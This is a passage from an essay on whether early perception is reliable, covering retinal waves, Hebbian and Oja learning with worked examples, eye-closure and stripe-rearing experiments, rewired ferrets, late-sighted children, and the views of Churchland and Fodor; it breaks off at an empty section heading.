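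The megapode shows that an animal can regulate itself without a long period of learning. It does not show that the chick's percepts follow payoffs rather than quantities, as Hoffman assumes based on his games. The chick, too, must drink when it is short of water and stop when it has had enough, so Anderson's argument applies to it as much as to an animal that learns. Because his argument is about correcting errors within a lifetime, whether or not the ability to do so is learned, it gives no special support to perception shaped by early experience.

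### What selection passes on to the learning rule

Hoffman is right that learning's speed does not free it from the influence of selection. Animals inherit the learning rules that determine which signals change the connections in their brains, and how. If a rule strengthens whatever connections bring food and safety, learning will tune percepts to payoff as selection does, but within a single lifetime. This would make perception more up to date without making it more truthful.

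But a learning rule can also respond to something other than payoff. It might group similar inputs, or bring two senses into agreement, as the owl's does when vision corrects its hearing. Selection would still have favoured the rule for its effect on fitness, but payoff would not determine what the animal learned from each experience. So we have to ask why selection would favour such a rule.

The models with several needs suggest an answer, though none of them includes learning. Suppose the agent in the small game forms its two percepts while young, when only middling amounts are any good, and keeps them for life. If it groups amounts by payoff, it will put 2 with 3 and 1 with 4, and will earn 1.5 when it later needs a large or a small amount. If it groups neighbouring amounts, it will earn 1.5 at first but 3 later. The longer the effects of early experience last, and the less an infant's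 needs resemble an adult's, the more selection should favour grouping neighbouring amounts. On this reasoning, early learning should depend less on immediate payoff when the effects of a critical period are permanent.

The argument would not apply to a species with a few fixed needs. It also does not show that the inherited learning rule produces accurate perception, because similar amounts in the world need not produce similar sensory activity. The prism-reared owl's rule also led to errors because it relied on vision. With plasticity, the challenge therefore applies to the learning rule. Plasticity also makes the challenge easier to meet, because selection cannot fit a rule in advance to every need an animal will have. How much an actual brain benefits depends on whether its early wiring is shaped by the structure of its input or by the rewards that come with it.

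## How early experience wires the sensory brain

Much of the brain's early wiring depends on which signals occur together, and food and safety play no direct role in it. In the visual system, this wiring begins before the animal can see. A mouse opens its eyes about two weeks after birth, but from a few days before birth, cells in its retina fire spontaneously in bursts that spread across the retina as waves. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* divides these waves into three stages. The earliest are diffuse and irregular. In roughly the first ten days after birth, slow waves cross large parts of the retina about once a minute. Faster waves then replace them, exciting first the cells that respond to brightening and, just afterwards, the cells that respond to dimming.

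The waves also reach the brain. According to *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits*, spontaneous activity in a young rodent's visual cortex becomes less frequent if experimenters remove the eye, and simultaneous recordings from the midbrain and the cortex show waves with matching origins and directions. Because the activity travels in waves, neighbouring retinal cells tend to fire together and distant ones do not. If connections strengthen when the cells at both ends are active together, this pattern can help lay out a map of the retina in the brain. It can also keep the two eyes' inputs apart, because waves in the two eyes coincide only by chance. Feller (2009), in *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections*, points out that when researchers disrupt the waves with drugs or by altering genes, the two eyes' inputs fail to separate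 properly in the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex.

Retinal waves carry no information about anything outside the eye, but they help wire the brain to preserve some of a scene's layout the first time the animal sees one, because the lens projects neighbouring parts of a scene onto neighbouring parts of the retina. Teh, Sibille and colleagues (2023), in *Retinal waves align the concentric orientation map in mouse superior colliculus*, propose a more specific benefit. Neurons in the mouse midbrain respond most strongly to edges at particular angles, and across the visual field these angles form circles around the centre of vision. This arrangement lines up with the way images stream across the eye as the mouse moves. Their model shows that the last stage of waves, which tend to travel in one direction, could produce the arrangement, though not that it does so in real mice.

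Some early structure does not seem to need waves. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* reports that neither waves nor visual experience contributed to how the retina organises its selectivity for orientation, the angle of a line or edge. But *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* reports that mice lacking the slow waves had almost no retinal selectivity for horizontal motion, whereas mice without visual experience developed normal motion maps. In the cortex, Wiesel (1981) concludes from his work with David Hubel, in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, that cells come to prefer particular orientations and to respond to both eyes through innate mechanisms. Visual experience then changes this organisation.

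### Hebb's rule and Oja's version

The psychologist Donald Hebb suggested in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. The simplest mathematical version is

Δw = ηxy,

where x is the activity arriving through a connection, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, w is the weight (strength) of the connection, Δw is the change in that weight, and η is a small number that sets the rate of learning. Reward does not appear in the rule. The rule has a fault, though. A stronger connection makes y larger, which strengthens the connection again, so the weights grow without limit. Erkki Oja proposed a remedy in 1982:

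Δw = ηy(x − yw).

The added term, −ηy²w, weakens each connection in proportion to its current weight. If y is the weighted sum of the inputs and we measure each input relative to its average, the weights settle on the direction in which the inputs vary most, the first principal component. The squares of the weights then add up to 1.

Consider a neuron with one connection from each eye. Both signals have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because the eyes see nearly the same scene. The average products of the inputs form the matrix

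C = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1],

and the weights stop changing on average when Cw = λw, where λ is the variance of the neuron's output. Equal weights of about 0.71 satisfy this with λ = 1.8, and equal but opposite weights satisfy it with λ = 0.2. Only the solution with the larger variance is stable, so the neuron ends up responding equally to both eyes.

Now cover the right eye, so that its signal is always zero. The output is w_L x_L, and Oja's rule becomes

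Δw_L = ηx_L²w_L(1 − w_L²) for the left eye and

Δw_R = −ηx_L²w_L²w_R for the right.

If the left weight starts out positive, it rises to 1 while the right weight shrinks to zero.

Both results are sensible ways of estimating what is in front of the animal. Suppose that 0.8 of the variance in each eye's signal comes from the scene and 0.2 is noise, independent in the two eyes. One eye alone gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 to 1, and the equally weighted sum gives 8 to 1. When one eye is covered, the best policy is to ignore it. The world is the same in both cases, but the rule fits the weights to the input, so the wiring reflects the world only as accurately as the input does. If the cover later comes off and the weights don't change, the neuron has half the signal-to-noise ratio it could have had.

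### What happened when one eye was closed

In the early 1960s, Wiesel and Hubel sewed one eyelid shut in young kittens for the first three months of life. Some light still came through the lid, but the kittens could not see shapes with that eye. In a normal cat, 84 per cent of cells in the primary visual cortex respond to either eye (Mitchell and Maurer, 2022, *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited*). After the closure, only one cell in 84 responded to the deprived eye (*Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*). The kittens could not see with that eye when it was reopened, and the main defect was in the cortex.

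Wiesel and Hubel inferred that the eyes' inputs compete for each cell. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* compares the loss with two of their other results. When they closed both eyes from birth, more than half of the cells still responded to both, so disuse alone would not explain the loss. When they covered the eyes alternately, so that the two never worked together, nearly all the cells came to respond to only one.

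| Early experience | Weights under Oja's rule | Cells in the cat's visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes open | Equal | 84% respond to either eye |
| One eye closed | All on the open eye | Almost none respond to the closed eye |
| Both eyes closed | Equal, if the weak signals remain correlated | More than half respond to both eyes |
| Eyes covered alternately | No mixture favoured | Nearly all respond to one eye only |

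Oja's rule fails to predict the last result. If the eyes' signals are equally strong but uncorrelated, no direction has more variance than another, so the rule does not drive a cell to settle on one eye. Real plasticity must involve stronger competition. Other evidence still supports the general idea behind the rule. A study covered in *Time Window of the Critical Period for Neuroplasticity* found that when one eye dominates a mouse's cortical cell, the weaker eye's preferred orientation shifts to match the dominant eye's, as expected if the dominant input determines when the cell fires and therefore which of the weaker inputs grow stronger.

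Monkeys showed the physical change more clearly. In a normal monkey's visual cortex, the inputs from the two eyes form alternating bands about half a millimetre wide. Wiesel describes a monkey whose right eye he and his colleagues closed at two weeks of age and kept closed for 18 months. The open eye's bands had widened and in places merged, leaving small strips for the closed eye. Closing an eye for just a few days had a substantial effect before six weeks of age. Sensitivity to closure then declined, and it disappeared by one and a half to two years of age.

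The monkeys also differed from the model in how they recovered. In the model, if both eyes are open again and all the weight is on the left, Oja's rule makes the right weight grow by 0.8η per step on average, and the neuron soon responds to both eyes. Wiesel reports on a monkey that had one eye closed only from day 21 to day 30. After four years of vision with both eyes, most of its cortical cells still did not respond to that eye. Its sight in the eye slowly improved, but only to between 20/80 and 20/100, compared with 20/40 in the other. The cortex could still change at that age. When the experimenters opened the closed eye of other monkeys at three or six weeks and closed the good one, nearly all the cells switched to the eye that had been closed first. An eye that already controlled most of the cells therefore tended to keep them unless something weakened its input. A few days of unusual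 experience can distort the wiring for years, even when ordinary experience follows while the brain is still plastic.

### How the critical period closes

In the model, closing the critical period amounts to reducing η to nearly zero. The actual timing is less certain than textbook dates suggest. Hubel and Wiesel (1970), in *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, found that kittens became vulnerable suddenly, near the start of the fourth week, and put the end of the period at around three months. Mitchell and Maurer point out that this end date rested on one animal, which the experimenters examined only after it had spent a long time with both eyes open and could have recovered. Later studies, which used very few cats, put the end at between eight months and a year. In people, clinical evidence cited by Wiesel suggests that the period may last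 until the age of five or even ten, with most of the vulnerability in the first year.

Different properties of the same cells also have different critical periods. Nigel Daw and his colleagues let kittens see movement in one direction through one eye, then switched both the open eye and the direction. As Mitchell and Maurer describe, most of the cells came to respond to the eye that was open last but preferred the direction the kitten saw first. An adult's cortex may therefore combine features learned in different periods of childhood, when conditions may have differed.

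Experience affects when the period closes. Keeping a cat in the dark from birth delays it, according to Mitchell and Maurer. *Brain Plasticity and Disease* explains that inhibition in the cortex has an important role in the closing, and in 1998 Takao Hensch and colleagues showed that the period also needs inhibition to begin. In mice bred without one of the enzymes that make GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, closing an eye had little effect until the researchers gave the mice a drug that strengthens inhibition. None of these mechanisms ensures that the wiring is accurate before it becomes hard to change.

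### Whether experience selects connections or builds them

Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski argue in *The neural basis of cognitive development* (1997) that activity from the environment guides the growth of new structure in the brain. The eye-closure experiments could instead mean that experience only removes existing connections. Quartz and Sejnowski call this view selectionism: the brain first grows too many connections, and activity determines which survive. If selectionism were right, experience could never give the brain a kind of representation that it had not inherited.

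Both sides have appealed to counts of synapses, the junctions between neurons. Pasko Rakic and colleagues found in 1986 that the density of synapses in monkeys peaked at two to four months in every cortical region they examined, then fell steeply. A later study that Quartz and Sejnowski discuss used more monkeys and found that density in the prefrontal cortex began to fall only at puberty, and then gradually. Human data were scarce, and the widely cited counts for one frontal region included no one between the ages of one and five. Density alone is also a poor guide, because a growing brain must add synapses to keep its density constant. We cannot tell from the counts alone whether a given connection survived because of experience or grew because of it.

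Raising animals among stripes seemed to offer a more direct test. In *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* (1970), Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper describe keeping kittens in the dark except for several hours a day, when the kittens saw only vertical or only horizontal stripes. When someone later waved a vertical stick, the kitten raised with vertical stripes chased it and the other kitten ignored it. When the stick was horizontal, the reverse happened. Blakemore and Cooper found no cells that preferred the orientation the kitten had not seen. The paper cites a similar experiment by Helmut Hirsch and Nico Spinelli, whose kittens saw vertical stripes with one eye and horizontal stripes with the other. All 21 neurons with elongated receptive fields responded to only one eye, and 20 of them preferred an orientation close to that of the stripes that eye had seen.

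These results have two possible explanations, which *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* calls the selection and instruction hypotheses. Cells that preferred the missing orientation might have stopped responding (selection), or they might have changed their preference to the orientation the kitten saw (instruction). An experimenter who records only from responsive cells could easily mistake selection for instruction.

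Michael Stryker and colleagues took precautions against this in *Physiological consequences for the cat's visual cortex* (1978). They reared nine cats that saw lines only inside opaque goggles, sampled cells at regular intervals through the cortex, and used a computer to test the cells' preferences. The people recording from the cells did not know what each cat had seen. Many cells were unresponsive or had no preferred orientation, and these lay in clusters among cells whose preferences were arranged in the normal, orderly way. This pattern would be expected if cells for the missing orientation had stayed in place but lost their function.

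Later evidence only partly supported selection. In 1999 Frank Sengpiel and colleagues imaged the cortex of cats reared with stripes and found that the familiar orientation occupied more of it than usual, which suggests that some cells had changed their preference. But orientations the cats had never seen still occupied a large part of the cortex, so Blakemore and Cooper's report that responses to them were completely absent seems to overstate the effect of the stripes. Experience seems both to remove some responses and to shift others toward what the animal has seen, but an inherited arrangement limits how much can change. This limit is partly a benefit for accurate perception, since a kitten that has seen only vertical edges keeps some capacity to see horizontal ones.

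### Visual input in the auditory cortex

Experimenters have also given a piece of cortex a different kind of input. Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology removed the normal auditory input to the thalamus in newborn ferrets, and fibres from the retina grew in its place. The auditory cortex then received signals from the eyes instead of the ears.

*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) compared four of these rewired ferrets with three normal ones. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex were as sharply selective for the angle of a line as cells in normal visual cortex. They also formed a map in which neighbouring cells preferred similar angles, but the map was less orderly. It had 1.1 "pinwheels", points around which all the preferred angles meet, per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex. The sideways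 connections within the rewired cortex partly resembled those of visual cortex and partly those of auditory cortex. Visual input therefore produced much of the organisation found in visual cortex, but the tissue still affected the result.

In a further experiment, researchers tested how the ferrets interpreted these signals. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the animals to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light that the normal side processed. They then showed a light to the rewired side. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that a ferret that found the signal more like a sound would go the way it had learned for sounds. The ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. They could still do so after the researchers damaged the normal visual pathway in the thalamus, but not after the researchers also destroyed the rewired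 auditory cortex.

The ferrets' behaviour shows that they classed the stimulus with lights, which is a narrower finding than Mind Hacks's conclusion that they experienced it as visual. Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that the test did not show that the new orientation map had any use, because detecting a light does not require it. They suggest that auditory and visual cortex already perform similar general operations, which the auditory cortex applied to the new input. Even so, the ferrets correctly distinguished light from sound despite a radical change in where their brains processed the light. If Makin and Krakauer are right, the cortex can manage this because its inherited methods suit more than one kind of input.

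### When one sense teaches another

A rule like Hebb's could explain how prisms shifted the hearing of Knudsen's owls. In the owl's midbrain, single neurons respond to both sights and sounds from the same direction. If prisms shift an owl's view 23 degrees to the right, a mouse rustling straight ahead activates a neuron that responds to objects seen 23 degrees to the right. The sound reaches both ears at the same time, so a Hebbian rule would strengthen the link between that zero time difference and the neuron, even though the sound comes from straight ahead. Over weeks, the same process for other directions would shift the whole auditory map.

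A similar shift occurs in ferrets, without prisms. *The plastic ear and perceptual relearning in auditory spatial perception* describes experiments in which researchers cut a muscle of one eye in newborn ferrets. This changed the eye's position, and the auditory map in the midbrain shifted to match as it developed. In all these animals, vision and hearing came to agree, but their agreement was not evidence that either was right.

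The owls' early experience also left a trace that did not show in their everyday behaviour. *Auditory Reserve and the Legacy of Auditory Experience* reports that adult owls that had worn prisms when young adapted quickly when Knudsen and his colleagues fitted them with prisms again. Old and new connections may therefore coexist, with only one set in use at a time. *Neural circuits underlying adaptation and learning in the perception of auditory space* reports that owls that had one ear plugged early in life learned to localise sounds with the plug in, made large errors when it came out, and gradually corrected them. In general, though, owls do best with the cues they heard in their first eight weeks.

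An animal's needs can influence this learning even though the teaching signal comes from vision. In 2005, Joseph Bergan, Knudsen and colleagues found that the auditory maps of adult owls wearing prisms shifted several times as far when the owls hunted live mice as when they ate dead ones. Hunting might make sights and sounds more informative, or the prospect of food might make the brain more plastic. Either way, the prisms determined which direction the map moved. In the earlier equation, reward could raise η without changing the weights the rule eventually settles on.

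### Children who gain sight late

Doctors knew before the eye-closure experiments that children born with cataracts often still see poorly after the cataracts are removed, and Wiesel says this helped inspire his work with Hubel. People who develop cataracts as adults can regain normal vision after removal, even if they had the cataracts for many years. This difference is consistent with a critical period in the cortex, but early cataracts do not affect every visual ability in the same way.

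Mitchell and Maurer compare people who had a cataract in one eye with people who had cataracts in both. Losing one eye's input harms acuity, the ability to see fine detail, more than losing both eyes' input does, as competition between the eyes would predict. Losing both does more harm on harder tasks, such as seeing the overall direction in a field of moving dots or a large shape made of scattered parts. If the only problem were poor signals from the primary visual cortex, the group with worse acuity should also do worse on these tasks. One possible explanation is that a single good eye gives the higher visual areas enough normal input to develop.

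In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a person born blind, who knew a cube and a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by sight alone on first being able to see. Late surgery also made it possible to test this question. Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested five people aged 8 to 17 in India within two days of surgery. Participants examined an unfamiliar shape resembling a toy brick and then had to choose it from a pair. They were right 98 per cent of the time when they felt the shape and chose by touch, and 92 per cent of the time when they saw it and chose by sight. When they felt the shape and chose by sight, they were right only 58 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Those retested days or months later had improved greatly without special training.

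The result counts against the idea that sight and touch share a complete inherited code for shape that works the first time someone sees, but it is not decisive. The philosopher John Schwenkler has objected that the participants could have matched pictures to pictures by features of the flat image, without yet being able to see the objects' three-dimensional form. They would then have had no visual impression of that form to match with what they touched. Some experiments also report that newborns recognise by sight a shape they have held, so the participants might have lost an early ability during years of blindness. Their fast improvement is easier to interpret. It shows that the brain could still learn whatever had been missing, well past the age when the cortex is most vulnerable.

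### Whether blurred vision helps infants learn

A newborn sees much less detail than an adult. Lukas Vogelsang, Marin Vogelsang, Pawan Sinha and others have proposed that this limitation helps infants learn to see, an idea they call the adaptive initial degradation hypothesis. If small patches of an image are too blurred to be useful, a learner has to rely on patterns that extend across larger areas, such as the arrangement of a whole face. It can add details later without giving up the broader patterns. A learner that starts with sharp images might instead come to depend on details that are useful only in familiar conditions.

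Children who gain sight late provide a test because their first images are usually sharper than a newborn's. *From Degraded Inputs to Robust Sensory Cognition* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these children have many normal visual abilities but particular trouble generalising and combining information over large areas. In a 2024 study, the same group found that late-sighted children recognised objects much less well in black-and-white pictures than in colour ones, whereas children with normal sight did about equally well with both. Newborns see colour and detail poorly, so most children have to learn at first from patterns of light and dark, while the late-sighted children could rely on colour from the start.

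Years of blindness might instead have caused the children's difficulties. Researchers can separate the two explanations using deep neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between layers of simple units. Vogelsang and colleagues trained some networks on blurred faces followed by clear ones, and others on clear faces alone. The networks that started with blur developed units that respond to larger areas of an image, and they recognised faces across a wider range of blur. Networks trained on grey images before coloured ones also coped better when colours changed. None of these networks had been through years of blindness, so missing the early blurred or grey images can be enough to cause such problems, at least in a network.

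It is uncertain how general the benefit of early blur is. In 2021, Hojin Jang and Frank Tong again trained networks on blurred images and then clear ones. Networks trained on faces stayed good at recognising blurred images, but those trained on objects lost this ability as training moved on to clear images, and their units shifted towards fine detail. The benefit of an early blurred stage therefore depends on what the learner has to recognise. The hypothesis also requires the effects of early learning to last, and the critical periods of a real brain might preserve them better than ordinary network training does.

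Hearing may develop in a similar way. *Butterfly effects in perceptual development* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to sound before birth, when the mother's body muffles high pitches and leaves the slower changes in pitch and rhythm. *Development of visual object recognition* (Ayzenberg and Behrmann) notes that even at four months, infants have very few feedback connections from higher to lower visual areas. In this anatomical sense, early perception might be fairly direct. But if the hypothesis is right, blur helps infants learn more reliable representations because it removes accurate detail from the input.

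### When learning narrows perception

Infants' perception of faces narrows much as their perception of speech sounds does. Olivier Pascalis and colleagues found in 2002 that six-month-olds could tell apart both individual monkeys and individual people by their faces, while nine-month-olds and adults could tell apart only the people. In a later experiment, infants whose parents regularly showed them pictures of named monkeys between six and nine months kept the ability to tell monkeys apart. The narrowing therefore depends on which faces an infant sees, not only on age.

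Yoichi Sugita controlled this experience more strictly by rearing infant monkeys for six months or more without letting them see any faces. At first they could tell individual human faces apart, and individual monkey faces too. He then let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month, after which it was good at telling faces of that kind apart and poor with the other. The monkeys already had some general capacity for faces before they saw any, and experience specialised it.

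Oja's rule shows why such specialisation can help in a familiar environment and hurt elsewhere. Suppose that local faces vary more in feature A (variance 3) than in feature B (variance 1), and that the two features are uncorrelated. A neuron that learns from these faces by Oja's rule puts all its weight on A and captures three-quarters of the variation among them. It captures only a quarter of the variation among unfamiliar faces with the opposite pattern, whereas a neuron that weighted A and B equally would capture half in both groups. Learning has therefore made the neuron less informative about unfamiliar faces, even though every face it learned from was real and clearly visible.

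Someone who cannot tell two monkeys apart may have too little information about them without misperceiving either one. With speech, people can misperceive what they hear, because they hear a foreign sound as an example of a familiar one. A Japanese listener who hears "ra" and "la" as the same consonant is wrong about the sounds, though the mistake matters only in languages that distinguish them.

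Hearing a foreign language is not always enough to keep infants from losing the ability to distinguish its sounds. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues gave nine-month-old American infants twelve sessions with Mandarin speakers who read and played with them. Afterwards the infants could distinguish a pair of Mandarin consonants about as well as infants in Taiwan. Other infants heard the same speakers on video or audio recordings and did no better than infants who had heard only English. The recordings contained the relevant sounds, so the sounds that reached the ear do not by themselves explain what these infants learned.

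## The argument that early perception is reliable because little stands between it and the world

Although recorded Mandarin did not help infants, young brains in most of the other experiments took on much of the structure of whatever reached them, and this encourages the optimist. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Sensory input largely sets the wiring of a young brain.
2. The world causes that input in regular ways.
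3. Goals, concepts and language as yet do little to filter it.
4. Learning driven by regular input, and by little else, comes to mirror the causes of that input.
5. The resulting representations are therefore reliable.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no single author seems to defend all of it. The first premise rests on experiments such as Wiesel and Hubel's eye closures. Few people would dispute the second, although Hoffman would deny that the causes are objects in space. Even if the second premise is true, input can depend on the world in a perfectly regular way and still leave its cause uncertain. For example, a ball and another ball twice as wide at twice the distance cast images of the same size. Most of the controversy is about the third and fourth premises.

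### Churchland's maps

Paul Churchland defends something close to the fourth premise in *Plato's Camera* (2012). The camera is the brain, and Churchland thinks experience leaves in it a picture of the world's lasting structure, meaning the kinds of things there are and how they resemble one another.

He bases this view on artificial neural networks. Isaac (2014), in *Review of Paul M. Churchland, Plato's Camera*, explains how such a network comes to represent categories. At any moment, the activity of the n units in its middle, or "hidden", layer is a list of n numbers, which can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. Inputs that produce similar activity lie close together in this space, and after training each category of input has its own region. The network can learn these regions without labels. In 1991 Garrison Cottrell described a network trained only to reproduce pictures of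 faces. Its hidden layer had fewer units than the input, so it had to compress each picture. After training, male and female faces lay in separate regions of the hidden space, and pictures of the same person lay together.

Churchland calls the corresponding process in brains "first-level learning". Experience gradually changes the strengths of synapses until groups of neurons form maps, each of one objective domain, such as faces or colours. Perceiving something means activating a point on one of these maps. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he first explains this learning with networks that correct their own errors, then replaces error correction with Hebb's rule, which is more realistic for neurons. At the second level, people apply an existing map to a new subject, as Newton did when he treated the moon's orbit as a kind of falling. At the third, they share and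 improve what they know through language and institutions. Only first-level learning matters for the argument about early perception, and Churchland thinks other animals have it too.

For Churchland, a map corresponds to its domain when distances on the map match similarities among the things it represents, which is the second-order resemblance that Edelman also relies on. To compare two maps, Churchland imagines laying one over the other and rotating it until they fit, and he accepts a partial fit. Nobody can step outside their own brain to compare a map with the world, so he tests maps by prediction. With a good map, our expectations repeatedly match where the senses next place us on it. He states this test for scientific theories, which he also regards as maps, and adds that successful theories tend to converge and unify over time.

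Isaac doubts this account of fit. France is roughly a hexagon, but most hexagons do not represent France, so a match in shape cannot be what makes a map about a particular thing. Symmetry also makes fit ambiguous. A map with four dots at the corners of a square fits four towns arranged in a square in eight ways, counting reflections, and nothing in the fit determines which dot stands for which town. Isaac also notes that two brains rarely use the same number of neurons for a given domain, and that Churchland does not explain how to compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions. The problem of comparing dimensions is easier to solve. Researchers can list how similar each pair of items is within each space and compare the lists, which have the same length however many neurons there are.

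Isaac's last objection concerns Churchland's realism. Even if neural maps have a structure that matches something outside, he asks why we should call that structure "objective" or "timeless". If we test a map by whether it produces successful expectations, the natural conclusion is that a good map helps its owner to cope. Isaac thinks this pragmatic view, close to that of Charles Sanders Peirce, would fit Churchland's neural arguments just as well. The optimist wants to conclude that early representations are true to the world, but if Isaac is right, these arguments show only that such representations are useful.

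The reviewers for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews dispute the idea that experience makes the maps. Churchland argues against innate knowledge because humans have far too few genes to specify all their neural connections. The reviewers reply that no nativist thinks genes specify connections one by one. Nativists claim only that some features of the mind develop without learning, and nothing in Churchland's account of maps rules that out. The reviewers mention that newborns can tell faces from scrambled faces, and that Sugita's monkeys could distinguish individual faces before they had seen any.

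The reviewers also point out that slow changes in synapses do not explain everything an animal learns. A bee learns the direction and distance of nectar from watching another bee's dance once, and a baboon that overhears a single quarrel can learn that two families have changed rank. Remembering which house a neighbour pointed out as hers requires a link between her place on a map of faces and the house's place on a map of locations, which neither map provides alone. Churchland might be able to explain such cases, but the reviewers complain that he does not try. So even if the optimist's argument succeeds, it supports only an animal's general sense of how things vary, not its knowledge of particular facts.

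### Whether infants learn before they act

The optimist can support the third premise with *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024). A foal walks on the day it is born, while a human baby typically takes about seven months to roll over and a year to walk. Cusack and colleagues reject the usual explanation, that the size of the mother's pelvis or the energy she can supply forces humans to be born with immature brains. They cite a model of the timing of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammals, in which human birth comes relatively late in the sequence. Brain scans also show that many of the networks found in adults are present at birth, and that sights and sounds activate the cortex within months.

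If the infant's brain is mature enough to learn, it needs a method of learning. Supervised learning trains a network on labelled examples, but infants know very few words before about eight months. Reinforcement learning requires actions that can bring rewards, and infants cannot do much. That leaves self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict or match parts of its own input. Developers now train large networks this way before adapting them to many tasks, and call the results foundation models. Cusack and colleagues propose that helpless infants do something similar. They suggest that infants first form representations that are not connected to actions or other outputs, and that walking, talking and naming later build on these representations.

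Much of the case is an analogy with simulated agents. Agents that learn to walk through reward need complete retraining before they can run, but agents that first watch without acting can adapt to many kinds of movement. Cusack and colleagues suggest that a long period of helplessness might benefit infants in the same way. They admit the difficulty that macaques have a much shorter helpless period than humans but seem to represent what they see in quite similar ways. They also acknowledge that infants choose some of their input through curiosity, and that contact with caregivers may act as a reward.

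If this proposal is right, the optimist can point to a period of life when learning depends on the input and hardly at all on what the infant wants. That would not establish that what the infant learns is true. In self-supervised learning, the prediction task does not matter in itself, and engineers judge the resulting representations by how useful they are later. An infant preparing for a wide range of unknown tasks might do best with an accurate representation, as agents with many goals did in Berke and colleagues' simulations, but Cusack and colleagues do not argue this.

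Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu, in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, deny that there is such a period. They point out that fetuses already learn how their movements change what they feel. Within weeks of birth, infants learn from rewards and cry in ways that attract their caregivers. Between two and five months, they begin making sounds to get a response, and the responses help their speech develop. By three months, their own experience of acting changes how they expect other people to act. At three to four months, language begins to shape what infants look at and how they group objects, long before they can speak.

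In their letter, Zettersten and colleagues also challenge the idea that delay is beneficial. If a long period of passive learning gave infants better representations, those who walk early should do worse later, but they tend to develop language earlier too. This evidence is suggestive at most. Early walkers might be maturing faster in general, and walking might give a child more to talk about. Either would hide a small disadvantage of a shorter passive period. Zettersten and colleagues prefer to explain human helplessness as a time for social learning, which infants prompt by smiling and seeking eye contact.

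Their evidence about action is stronger, but goals can affect what an infant learns in more than one way. A baby who turns towards faces and away from walls gets an unrepresentative sample of the world, although every image in it comes from something real. The baby might be poor at telling walls apart without being wrong about faces. If reward instead determined which stimuli the brain treated as alike, as it does for Hoffman's interface animals, an infant might represent a pebble and a berry as the same thing because both were comforting to hold. Zettersten and colleagues show that infants choose and provoke much of their input, but not that reward determines which things infants see as alike, so their reply weakens the third premise without refuting it. The effect of language at three to four months is a more direct problem, because it leaves very little time for learning that language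 does not affect.

### Whether beliefs can change what we see

Babies have goals, but presumably few beliefs. In the 1980s Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland disagreed about whether beliefs can change perception even in adults. *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (Churchland, 1988) describes Fodor as holding that early visual processing relies on built-in assumptions, such as that space has three dimensions and that nearer objects hide farther ones, and that later beliefs can't alter these assumptions or the processing that uses them. Fodor's main example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which angled strokes at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them.

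If Fodor is right, beliefs do not filter early vision at any age. This would support part of the third premise but remove the special status of infancy.

Churchland replies that even if Fodor were right, perception would not be neutral between theories. A judgement is neutral only if its truth does not depend on questionable assumptions about the world. If everyone were built with the same fixed assumptions, they would agree whether or not those assumptions were true. He calls this "a universal dogmatism". The same reply applies to the optimist's argument, because an infant without beliefs may still perceive according to assumptions it did not choose.

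Churchland also thinks Fodor is wrong about the facts. We can make an ambiguous drawing switch between a duck and a rabbit by thinking of it differently. If someone closes one eye and imagines a folded card turned inside out, a slight shadow on one half starts to look like a difference in colour. People who wear lenses that turn the visual world upside down are badly disoriented at first but learn to move normally in about a week, and the world reportedly stops looking upside down. Churchland adds that more connections run from the visual cortex back to the thalamus than from the thalamus to the cortex, which would be surprising if higher processing had no influence on lower processing.

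These examples do not all count equally against Fodor. He could say that switching from duck to rabbit involves a change in where we look or attend, and that belief has no further effect. The lenses also fit his claim about belief rather well. People who put them on know at once that the lenses invert everything, but they adjust through a week of reaching, walking and bumping into things, not through that knowledge. Churchland accepts that simply adopting a belief rarely changes how things look, and says that nobody ever claimed otherwise. He and Fodor really disagree about whether long practice counts as thought affecting perception. Their disagreement hardly matters for the third premise, because a baby has had little practice in applying theories of any kind. Infants also have few feedback connections between visual areas at four months, so Churchland's anatomical argument is weaker for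 them than for adults.

Churchland's explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion is a bigger problem for the view that early perception is reliable. On a common account he cites, people learn to correct for the way things look smaller at a distance. The strokes at the ends of the lines resemble the corners of rooms and buildings, so they trigger this correction even though both lines are equally far away. If that account is right, ordinary experience can train vision to make an assumption that later produces an error, without any influence from beliefs.

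Churchland thinks that learning a theory can make perception more or less accurate, depending on the theory. He describes an imaginary community whose members grow up believing that hot objects contain a fluid under pressure. When they touch a hot kettle, they seem to feel this pressure as directly as we feel heat, but there is no such fluid. Learning a better theory can improve perception in the same way. Someone who had learned to hear pitch as frequency could hear the sound of a passing car drop from 262 to 220 cycles per second and estimate its speed at about 65 miles an hour. Churchland therefore agrees with the fourth premise, but he would reject the idea that infants perceive reliably because they lack theories.

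### What the brain brings to its input

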